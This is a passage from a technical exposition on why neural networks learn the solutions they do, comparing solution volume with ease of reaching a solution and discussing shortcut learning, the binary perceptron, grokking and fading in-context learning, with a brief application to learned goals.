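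A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and they were the same functions. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 20% of the training labels randomised and a test set of 50 images:

| | Correct labels | 20% of labels randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks whose function also turned up in random sampling | 97.7% | 24.3% |
| Random samples whose function also turned up in training | 99.96% | 99.3% |
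| Average test error after training | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average test error under random sampling | 1.61% | 5.80% |

With randomised labels, training still found nearly all the common functions, but about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that random sampling never produced. The researchers attribute this to label noise evening out the volumes, which lets other influences decide the outcome. Training and random sampling also matched less closely with 1,000 training images than with 20,000. Batch size had a smaller effect. With a different loss and optimiser, raising it from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

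The researchers measured accessibility by how many starting points lead to each function, and found that it mostly tracks volume. They stopped each run as soon as it fitted the data, so it had no time to move between solutions. The agreement in the first column therefore does not show that training reached equilibrium.

Evolution is a close parallel. Many different RNA sequences fold into the same structure, and some structures have far more sequences than others. In 2014 Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis described how a population tends to reach the structures with many sequences first, and called this the "arrival of the frequent". Suppose one mutation in 1,000 produces structure A, while one in 10 million produces a fitter structure B. A will appear about 10,000 times sooner on average, and the population may settle on it long before B appears.

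In this parallel, volume matters because it makes a structure quick to find. In chemical terms, this is a case of kinetic control in which the more common product also forms faster. The fact that training runs tend to end at large-volume functions is therefore weak evidence of thermodynamic control, unless the runs also had time to leave the solutions they reached first.

### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

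In a more drastic test, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2022) replaced gradient descent with a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that generalise poorly.

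Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) attributed that result to how the networks were initialised and the loss normalised in the earlier experiment. In their own experiments, guessing did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks. But guessing takes so much computation that they were limited to two classes and at most 32 training examples. If each label were guessed by a coin flip, matching all 32 would take about 4.3 billion attempts. Yang and colleagues (2026) studied larger datasets using a method from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the most common networks with low training loss generalised at least as well as trained ones.

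Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied image classifiers with at least 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, so there are more than 10^22,000 possible networks. To estimate how many networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy, they used an algorithm that flips a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is and steers away from the common ones. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, its estimates give the relative number of networks at each one.

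The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images, across three architectures and two datasets. This result fits the bound in *Deep lifts*, which also tightens with more examples, and it reconciles the earlier experiments. But the networks had two-valued weights and were trained on at most 600 images, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

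Drawing parameters at random would practically never produce a trained language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a chance of one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random parameters would land in the immediate neighbourhood of Pythia 31M, a small language model, and behave almost identically to it. The estimate is rough because the method tends to understate the volume of such regions.

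Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples every parameter setting in proportion to its Bayesian probability. They prefer the weaker claim that the share of runs ending in each low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume. They found that overfitted networks occupied smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalised well. The weaker claim predicts this result, but we would also see it if large regions were simply easier to reach.

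### A case where the simple solution is rare but easy to reach

Theoretical work includes a case where the most common solutions are not the ones learned fastest. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. In its experiments on network width, the network received 15 measurements of a five-by-five table. The true table had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. Fifteen measurements leave a ten-dimensional family of tables that fit perfectly, and almost none of them have rank one.

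The network forms its table by multiplying matrices of weights. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the network gets wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than chance. In a very wide network, the table's entries behave like independent random numbers, so the measurements carry no information about the rest of the table. The proof covers networks with no activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) and networks with certain symmetric activation functions. Gradient descent generalised well at every width they tried with these activation functions.

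Greater depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices nearly always produces a matrix close to rank one, so the guesses that fit the data also tend to be right. The proof for depth is narrower, since it applies only when the true table has rank one, the network has no activation functions and the weights are rescaled.

In the wide network, gradient descent finds a simple solution that occupies a negligible share of the volume. The guarantee in *Deep lifts* weakens in proportion to width, so this result does not contradict it. Alexander and colleagues drew the weights for their guesses at a standard scale but started gradient descent from much smaller weights, so their experiment does not separate the effect of gradient descent from that of its starting point.

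### How gradient descent comes to learn simple functions first

The small starting weights matter because of how learning begins. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why networks often learn in stages, with the loss staying almost level, then dropping quickly, then levelling off again. They measure a function's simplicity by the number of units a network needs to express it. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that scans an image) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the input).

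A large network can reproduce the best solution of a smaller one. For example, a network with two units can copy the best one-unit solution in ways such as giving the second unit zero weights or splitting the first unit's work between the two. The slope of the loss is still zero there, but the extra unit usually adds a direction in which the loss decreases. Such a point is called a saddle, after the seat that curves up in one direction and down in another. The loss of a wide network therefore has a series of saddles, each corresponding to the best solution with one, two, three or more units.

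There are also paths between these saddles along which a wide network can still compute only what a narrower one could. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so without noise they stay identical and act as a single unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero likewise stays at zero.

Training stays near these paths because some parts of the network grow much faster than others. Zhang and colleagues worked this out for two kinds of two-layer network.

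In a two-layer linear network, the weights for each pattern linking inputs to outputs initially grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the pattern's strength in the data. If the weights start at 0.001 and two patterns have strengths of 1 and 0.5, the weights for the stronger pattern reach 1 after about 6.9 units of time, when those for the weaker one have reached only 0.03. The output depends on the product of the two layers' weights, so the weaker pattern contributes only about 0.001, and the network temporarily behaves like one with a single hidden unit.

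In a simplified attention layer, each head's growth rate itself increases as the head grows. The simplest equation of this type is

dv/dt = v²

which gives v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second is still at 0.002. A small random advantage at the start therefore decides which head learns first.

The two mechanisms imply different effects of width. Adding units to a linear network should have little effect, because the data determine its stages of learning. Adding heads to the attention layer should shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more random draws. Zhang and colleagues confirmed both predictions in simulations.

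They also identify when staged learning should fail. Large random starting weights place the network far from the paths where it behaves like a narrower one, so the plateaus disappear. Linear networks learn equally strong patterns at the same time. Networks that use tanh, a common smooth activation function, probably do not generally learn in stages. The detailed analysis covers only two-layer networks trained by noiseless gradient descent with tiny steps, although many deeper networks showed similar stages in simulations.

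A network that learns the stronger pattern first can still learn the weaker one, because a saddle point has a downhill direction that training will follow with enough time. But this can take a long time. If the weaker pattern's strength were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the network would need about 138 units of time to learn it, compared with 6.9 for the stronger one. A run that ended at time 50 would leave the network with a simple solution, even though further training would have reached a better one.

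If the first simple function a network learns fits the training data perfectly, the gradients vanish, so the solution learned fastest can become permanent. It can persist without a barrier around it because the alternatives fit the training data no better.

### When an easy feature wins over a more reliable one

Cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, never quite reaches zero, but its gradient on a correctly classified example soon becomes small. With two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the log-odds of the correct answer reach 5, p is 0.993 and the gradient is about 75 times smaller. A feature that the network learns early can therefore leave little gradient for learning any other.

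Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) named this effect gradient starvation. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe their result as showing that a network can minimise the loss using only some of the predictive features while others go unnoticed. They also cite Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020), whose paper *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* is among those that found networks preferring features with a linear relation to the label over features that require a nonlinear calculation. (This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who studied goal misgeneralisation.)

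Such preferences do not show whether ease of learning can outweigh reliability, because the preferred feature may be just as reliable as the alternative. Pezeshki and colleagues' measure of a feature's strength also mixes the two properties. Hermann and colleagues separated them, defining a feature's predictivity as how often it indicates the correct label and its availability as how easily a network can extract it from the input.

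They generated data from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so at most 90% of the time. They then spread both features across 100 input numbers. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input by a constant, which didn't change how often it indicated the correct label. In other experiments, they made the core feature harder to recover by passing it through additional random network layers.

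They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 points, including many where the features disagreed. Each network's score was how closely its answers followed the shortcut minus how closely they followed the core feature. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so they subtracted that classifier's score and called the remainder the shortcut bias. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would.

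When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. In one example the bias was 0.53. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

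Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, with the circle covering four times as many pixels as the square. A standard image classifier relied too much on the circle even when the square was more predictive. They also used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, labelled by type of bird. The bird was 99% predictive, yet networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the networks rely more on the bird.

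Their theory predicts that very wide two-layer ReLU networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary between classes. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature should dominate once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the threshold in practice.

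Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an accessible solution against a better one. It does not demonstrate a trap, because Hermann and colleagues defined the best solution by its accuracy on the population of possible examples. Their default network had more than 100,000 weights and only 3,200 examples to fit, so it could rely on the shortcut, memorise the exceptions, and score as well in training as a network that relied on the core feature.

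The experiment also does not fully separate speed from volume. Neurons with random weights respond most strongly to the largest inputs, so randomly drawn networks would probably depend on the amplified feature too. Telling the explanations apart would require measuring learning speed and volume separately, as described earlier.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) makes a partial comparison by measuring the availability of features in trained networks and checking it against the order in which they were learned. On the bird photographs, a shortcut that the network learned faster than the correct label also had higher availability. But availability rose when the shortcut correlated more closely with the correct label, so the measure does not separate how easily a shortcut is learned from how well it predicts the label. The measure also failed to detect a second shortcut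 that the network learned later.

### A case where the reachable solutions are the rare ones

In the examples so far, the accessible solution has often been one that developers would want to avoid. The binary perceptron, a model of a single artificial neuron, shows that it can also be one they would want. Each weight is either +1 or −1. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the total. How hard it is to train depends on α, the number of training examples per weight.

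Almost all the weight settings that classify every example correctly are isolated. Changing a few weights produces errors, and reaching another solution requires changing a sizeable fraction of them. Algorithms that move in small steps cannot find these isolated solutions in a reasonable time. The algorithms that do solve the problem end up in rare regions where many solutions lie close together.

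Suppose there were a million isolated solutions and one cluster of 1,000. A random draw would pick a solution from the cluster about once in 1,000 attempts, while a step-by-step search might end there nearly every time. In the actual model, the ratio of isolated to clustered solutions grows exponentially with the number of weights.

Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, examined what happens when the correct answers come from another binary perceptron, called the teacher. The error on new inputs is arccos(r)/π, where r is the share of weights that match the teacher's minus the share that do not. An r of 0.9 means an error of about 14%. They found four ranges:

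| Examples per weight | Settings with no training error | What the algorithm can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.154 | A wide region and many isolated settings | The wide region |
| 1.154 to 1.249 | The teacher and other isolated settings | A wide region with some training errors |
| 1.249 to 1.492 | The teacher only | A wide region with some training errors |
| Above 1.492 | The teacher only | The teacher |

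Below 1.154, the search finds exceptionally rare solutions because they are easier to reach than others that score equally well. Between 1.154 and 1.492, a setting with no training errors exists but the search cannot reach it, so this is a trap as defined earlier.

Whether the trap does harm depends on which solution training misses. Malatesta and colleagues calculated that settings in the wide regions make substantially fewer errors on new inputs than typical settings at the same temperature, so missing a typical isolated solution does no harm. But above 1.249 the only perfect solution is the teacher, which would make no errors, so failing to reach it lowers accuracy.

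If the loss counts errors, typical settings remain isolated at every finite temperature. A smoother penalty that grows with the size of each mistake can remove the isolation at positive temperatures. The choice of loss can therefore change which solutions dominate at equilibrium, even when the perfect solutions are the same.

Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, looks for the feature of the landscape that makes solutions reachable. He studies a related model in which the total must stay within a fixed distance of zero, and counts only solutions that belong to a chain in which each solution differs only slightly from the next. Such chains exist only when the permitted distance is large enough or the examples are few enough, and he expects local algorithms to succeed in the same range. The solutions on the chains become more robust as the task gets harder.

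In the perceptron, isolated solutions are more numerous overall, but a solution in a wide region has more solutions close to it. This local density, rather than the total number, predicts which solutions algorithms find. Measures of local volume, such as the LLC or Scherlis and Belrose's estimate, describe a solution's surroundings and can miss a huge number of scattered alternatives.

These results come from a single neuron with random inputs. Malatesta and colleagues used a message-passing algorithm suited to finding wide regions rather than ordinary gradient descent, and they calculated the thresholds with partly approximate methods from statistical physics. Even so, the model is a counterexample to the claim that a search must end at the most common solution.

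### From functions and features to goals

Volume is a good predictor of which function training finds when the labels are clean and the examples are plentiful. It predicts poorly in very wide matrix models and in the binary perceptron, where the search ends at rare solutions. Networks can also rely on a more available feature when another is modestly more predictive. Accessibility therefore affects what networks learn, although the experiments with real data rarely show that training missed a solution with a better training score.

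Extending this to goals requires considering how hard it is to learn to act on a feature, as well as how easy the feature is to detect. In the coin game, the coin and the wall at the end of the level are both visual features, and changing their size or colour could vary their availability. But an agent that detects the coin must still learn to pursue it by connecting what it sees to a long series of moves, guided by a reward that may arrive only at the end. A goal that depends on an easily visible object could still be hard to learn if the object is difficult to reach.

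A goal also corresponds to many functions. Two agents may both pursue the coin but jump at different moments, so they would count as different functions in the comparison of trained and randomly sampled networks. To measure the goal's volume, researchers would have to add up the volumes of all the policies that pursue it both in training and in other situations. None of the experiments above did this.

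More data may not help as it did for Pakman and colleagues. Their extra images ruled out functions that generalised badly, but more levels with the coin at the right-hand end rule out neither of the tied goals.

Finally, the datasets in these experiments stayed fixed while the networks learned. An agent's actions determine which situations it sees next, so a goal it learns early can change the evidence it gets for learning another. An agent that has already learned to run to the right may rarely explore places where a different goal would earn more reward. This could strengthen the advantage of whichever goal is learned first, but supervised experiments on features cannot measure the effect.

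## Training for longer: what grokking shows

A chemist who suspects kinetic control can leave the reaction alone and check later whether the product has changed. The equivalent in training is to keep going with the same examples and settings after the network fits every example. Usually little changes, but sometimes a network that has memorised its training examples starts to answer new ones correctly thousands of steps later. Researchers call this grokking.

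### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

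In the best-known run, the network trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible divisions and answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. Its loss on these unseen divisions rose for most of that time. A developer who followed the common practice of stopping training when performance on held-out examples gets worse would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

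The data stayed the same during the run and only training time changed, so the amount of data cannot have passed the critical sample size n*. But the length of the wait did depend on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing 1% of the table from the training data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, a cut from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long.

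On some tables, the network never generalised within the permitted number of steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even when it was trained on 95% of the table. So a better solution may exist even if long training doesn't find it.

### What happens during the wait

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113.

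The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It converts a and b into angles, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The cosine is 1 for the correct answer at every k. A single k is not enough to identify that answer reliably. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, almost the same as the correct one, but at k = 35 it gets −0.99. Adding the five cosines leaves only the correct answer with a high total.

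Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. They tracked the general method by measuring how well the network did when they kept only these five frequencies in its output. They tracked how much the network still relied on memorised answers by removing those frequencies and measuring how well it did on the training examples.

| Stage | Epochs (passes through the data) | What changes |
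|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network fits its training examples without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The general method grows and the weights shrink, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | The network sheds its memorised answers, the weights shrink sharply and test loss drops |

The network built its general method over about 8,000 epochs, but its accuracy on new sums rose only when the memorised answers stopped interfering. The jump in test performance is therefore a misleading sign of when the method began to form.

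### Why the slower solution wins

Both methods answer every training example correctly, so something other than training accuracy must favour the general one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that it is weight decay. On their account, the network contains both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces the same outputs with smaller weights.

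Under cross-entropy loss, a network that already answers correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. To do this, it increases its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A more efficient circuit produces more confidence for the same penalty.

Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits, and let P_G and P_M be the sizes of their weights at a strength of 1. (Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared weights.) In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength w has weights of size w^(1/κ)P. The penalty is then proportional to

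w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²

On the training examples the two circuits give the same outputs, so the fit depends only on the total w_G + w_M. The best split is the one with the smallest penalty for that total. If κ is less than 2, it is

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

In their simulation, P_G is 1, P_M is 2 and κ is 1.2. The exponent is then 3, so the generalising circuit is 8 times as strong as the memorising one. With a total strength of 9, the penalty is about 156 if the network only memorises, 39 if it only generalises and 36 at the 8-to-1 split, so the lowest-loss solution still contains a little memorisation. If κ is 2 or more, all the strength goes to the more efficient circuit.

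Grokking requires the generalising circuit to be both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorising one. In the simulation, the generalising circuit started from a value 200 times smaller than the memorising circuit's and began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. When the two circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, it never grew and the network kept memorising. A test for kinetic control requires the same conflict between speed and score.

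The two solutions have the same training accuracy, but the general solution is strictly better on the full objective, which includes weight decay. The network is moving toward that solution during the long plateau.

### The critical dataset size

Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A network that has memorised 1,000 sums has to change its weights to store another one, whereas a network that can add already gives the right answer. P_M therefore rises with the number of examples, while P_G stays the same. The two are equal at a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient.

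For example, suppose the square of P_M is proportional to the number of examples and the two circuits are equally efficient at 1,500 examples. At 6,000 examples, P_M is twice P_G, which gives the 8-to-1 split in favour of generalising. At 375 examples, P_M is half of P_G, and the split is 8 to 1 in favour of memorising. The formula for the split does not include the strength of weight decay, so that strength should affect how long the change takes but not the critical size.

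This threshold resembles n* in singular learning theory, but it depends on the size of the weights instead of on the local learning coefficient.

In one of several tests of this account, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which have no pattern to learn, so the networks could only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used only the trigonometric method did not.

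The account also predicts that grokking can be reversed. Varma and colleagues took a network that had trained on all the sums and continued training it on only a subset of them. If the subset was small enough, the network's accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to near zero, even though nothing in the subset contradicted what it had learned. Its accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. As predicted, this "ungrokking" began at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues found the same reversal in many of nine further tasks.

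Ungrokking is strong evidence that the objective determines where training ends up. The networks started at the general solution but moved to the memorised one when memorising scored better. This is like the warmed mixture of HBr products, in which existing molecules changed from one form to the other.

However, the networks' final accuracy depended on where they started. Some networks that started at the general solution ended with about 70% accuracy when trained on 800–1,000 examples, whereas a network that started from random weights reached about 70% with around 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

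They also found that, on small datasets, networks that began at the general solution always reached a lower final training loss than networks that began from random parameters. Training from scratch had therefore not found the better solution, which fits the definition of a trap. But networks converge extremely slowly on so little data, so those that began at random may have needed more time. In related runs near the critical size, some networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

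### Drifting along a valley

A network can change its solution after a long wait without crossing a barrier. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, so the solutions form a straight line.

Training starts at (−1, 1) and quickly reaches a point near (0, 2). There the model correctly predicts 2 for 1 + 1, but predicts 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the model along the line to about (1, 1), where the squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4 and the model adds any two numbers almost correctly. The loss on the training example stays close to zero during this move.

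If the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, the distance to (1, 1) halves every 0.35/λ units of training time during the slide. That is 35 units for λ = 0.01 and 3.5 units for λ = 0.1. As the penalty weakens, the wait grows in proportion to 1/λ, not exponentially.

Muşat proves that something similar holds for a broad class of networks. Once a network fits its data perfectly, the slope of the loss points almost directly back towards the set of zero-loss solutions and barely moves the network along that set. Weight decay therefore controls movement along the set, pushing the network in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest. The proof assumes squared-error loss, smooth networks, very small weight decay and learning steps small enough to treat training as continuous. It doesn't guarantee that the network reaches the smallest possible weights.

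Muşat tested whether this could explain grokking by simulating the first layer of a two-layer network on modular addition, using an equation derived from the theory. Training loss was exactly zero throughout, yet the network began to generalise after about 1,000 steps and arranged the numbers on circles.

### Escaping over a barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose an explanation much closer to chemistry. They studied linear networks with three layers of weights, 170 parameters in all, that had to learn two features with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. If a network represents a feature of strength η with strength s, that feature contributes

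½(s − η)² + (3β/2) s^(2/3)

to the total loss, where β sets the strength of weight decay. When s is very small, the second term rises faster than the first term falls. A network that ignores the feature therefore has to get worse before it can get better. In a network with two layers, the exponent is 1 instead of 2/3 and this barrier disappears.

Ersoy and Wiesner used weight decay to trap networks on purpose. They set it high enough for a network to drop the weaker feature, reduced it to a level at which the network could represent both, and continued training. They compared these networks with others that started from random parameters:

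| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | About 10 epochs |
| Trapped with one feature | About 5,500 epochs |
| Trapped with no features | More than 10,000 epochs, in two jumps |

They also varied the learning rate. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the inverse of the learning rate, as Kramers's formula predicts if gradient noise acts as heat. In another experiment, they trained a trapped network on only 25 examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, which looks much like grokking.

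Two details weaken the main result. The paper describes the two-feature solution as the global minimum, but by its formula, learning the weaker feature lowers the total only when β is below about 0.295. At the value used, 0.32, ignoring that feature contributes 0.320 to the total and learning it contributes 0.340, so the network may have escaped to a slightly worse solution. The 25-example experiment avoids this problem because it used a much smaller β. The escape times also implied a barrier about 50 times higher than the one Ersoy and Wiesner calculated. They attribute this to the network's many other dimensions, but in their formula, that effect multiplies every escape time by roughly the same factor and should not change how the times depend on temperature.

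The larger difficulty is that networks with random starting parameters, which grokking experiments normally use, were not trapped. Noise-driven escape can produce a similar delay, but only if the network first becomes trapped.

### Which picture fits grokking

Only escape over a barrier corresponds to the usual picture of a metastable product. The two explanations make different predictions, some of which researchers can check in existing runs:

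| | Escape over a barrier | Drift along a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during the change | Rises, then falls | Stays level or falls slowly |
| Effect of removing the noise | The network stays where it is | The network still moves |
| Waiting time | Grows exponentially as noise weakens | Grows in proportion as weight decay weakens |
| Repeated runs from the same trained network | Very different waiting times | Similar waiting times |
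| Signs of the new solution during the wait | Few or none | Steady growth |

The modular addition experiments mostly fit the second column. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. computed each step from the whole training set, so no noise from random batches could push the network over a barrier. The general method also grew steadily during the plateau while the weights shrank.

The efficiency model can describe either case. With κ = 1.2, shifting strength from memorising to generalising lowers the penalty from the start. With κ = 3 and the same circuits, the penalty has to rise by about 0.5% before it falls to a quarter of its original value. This is the same kind of barrier as in the three-layer linear networks. The model allows lasting mixtures of the two circuits only when κ is below 2, where there is no barrier. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 runs near the critical dataset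 size, and at least six runs ended with one.

Physicists have disagreed about whether grokking resembles a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel make this comparison in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the theory as two competing minima, memorising and generalising, that exchange stability. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, a later paper by Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no entropy barrier and likened grokking to the slow settling of a glass. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

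Power and colleagues trained the best-known grokking run without weight decay, so neither Varma's explanation nor Muşat's proof applies to it directly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent by itself weakly favours efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking is slower and harder to produce without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularisation (weight decay or a similar pressure towards simpler solutions).

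### How far the result extends

Grokking shows that the solution a network learns first may be temporary, even when it fits every training example. But the solution that replaces it is better only by the standard the developers chose. With a different penalty or a smaller dataset, the memorised solution would have been the stable one.

This limits what longer training can do for learned goals. In modular addition, memorising requires larger weights with every new example. Running to the right in the coin game is already a general rule, so more levels with the coin at the right-hand end do not require larger weights. The rule may well need smaller weights than recognising the coin, in which case weight decay could favour it however long training continued. Longer training would help only if the full objective favoured the intended goal.

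Developers can also remove the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, eliminated grokking on arithmetic tasks and produced it on images, language and molecules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that the size of the starting weights controls whether grokking occurs. Large starting weights let a network memorise quickly, but weight decay must then shrink them a lot before the network generalises. The delay also disappeared when Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough sums to learn from, and performance on training and test examples improved together.

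The delay doesn't require a neural network either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. The paper also shows that adding irrelevant inputs to arithmetic data can induce the delay.

These results are evidence against treating grokking as a universal stage of learning, but they are consistent with the comparison with chemistry, where temperature and time also determine whether a fast-forming product is ever visible. A long delay in a small experiment is a poor guide to the delay in another run with different starting weights, data and penalties.

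Large language models are further from these conditions than most networks. Developers usually train them for about one pass through their data, whereas the arithmetic networks were trained on each example thousands of times. Varma and colleagues add that a sharp transition requires two distinct groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient, the other learned slowly but efficient. Language draws on many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, so any improvements would probably overlap and look gradual.

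### Evidence from language-model pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in the pretraining of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The researchers took ten versions of the model saved at different points in training, briefly trained each one to follow instructions, and then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

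A training text counted as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed there. Benchmark scores generally started to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a substantial number of texts, and the lag was longer for mathematics and code. The model generalised at different times for different groups of data, and the delay between memorising and generalising tended to be longer for groups it memorised later.

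The sharpest curves in the study should be read with caution. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, then paired each group with similar training texts. A group selected this way will show a jump at that point, whatever the cause. They also left out most of the questions that the model never learned.

"Memorised" also has a weaker meaning here than in arithmetic. A model that makes one pass through the data can have a low loss on a text it has not yet seen because the text resembles earlier ones. The study therefore doesn't show that a general solution replaced a memorised one.

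It does provide evidence that the model keeps changing internally after the loss has levelled off. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. After the model had memorised the texts, the routes that different texts took through these sub-networks became more similar, which suggests that the model was sharing more of its computation between them.

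*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking matters for language models because developers are running out of high-quality text. They may respond by training for longer, with many passes through the same text, which would make their runs more like the arithmetic experiments. The book offers no new evidence that language models would then go through the same transition.

### A useful ability that fades

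In grokking, the more useful solution arrives later. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan et al., 2023) reports the opposite order for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the network's weights. A language model uses this ability when a user shows it a few examples of an unfamiliar format and asks for another.

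In one experiment, transformers received sequences of handwritten characters with labels, followed by one more character to label. The network could find a matching character earlier in the sequence and copy its label, or it could remember from training which label belonged to each character. Both strategies worked on the training sequences. To tell the strategies apart, the test sequences gave familiar characters new labels, which only a network that used the context could get right.

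The networks first learned to use the context and then gradually stopped, while their training loss continued to fall. An earlier study with the same settings ended after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so it did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate as shallower ones. The decline was slower with more kinds of character.

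As in grokking, weight decay determined which solution lasted. At moderate strengths it reversed the result, so that the ability to use the context lasted as long as the experiments did and the memory of fixed labels faded. This suggests that the context strategy needs smaller weights but fits the training data slightly less well. Singh and colleagues suggest that the fit is worse because the attention heads that find the matching character always spread a little attention over the rest of the sequence. The match is therefore never quite perfect, and remembering the labels may give a marginally lower loss.

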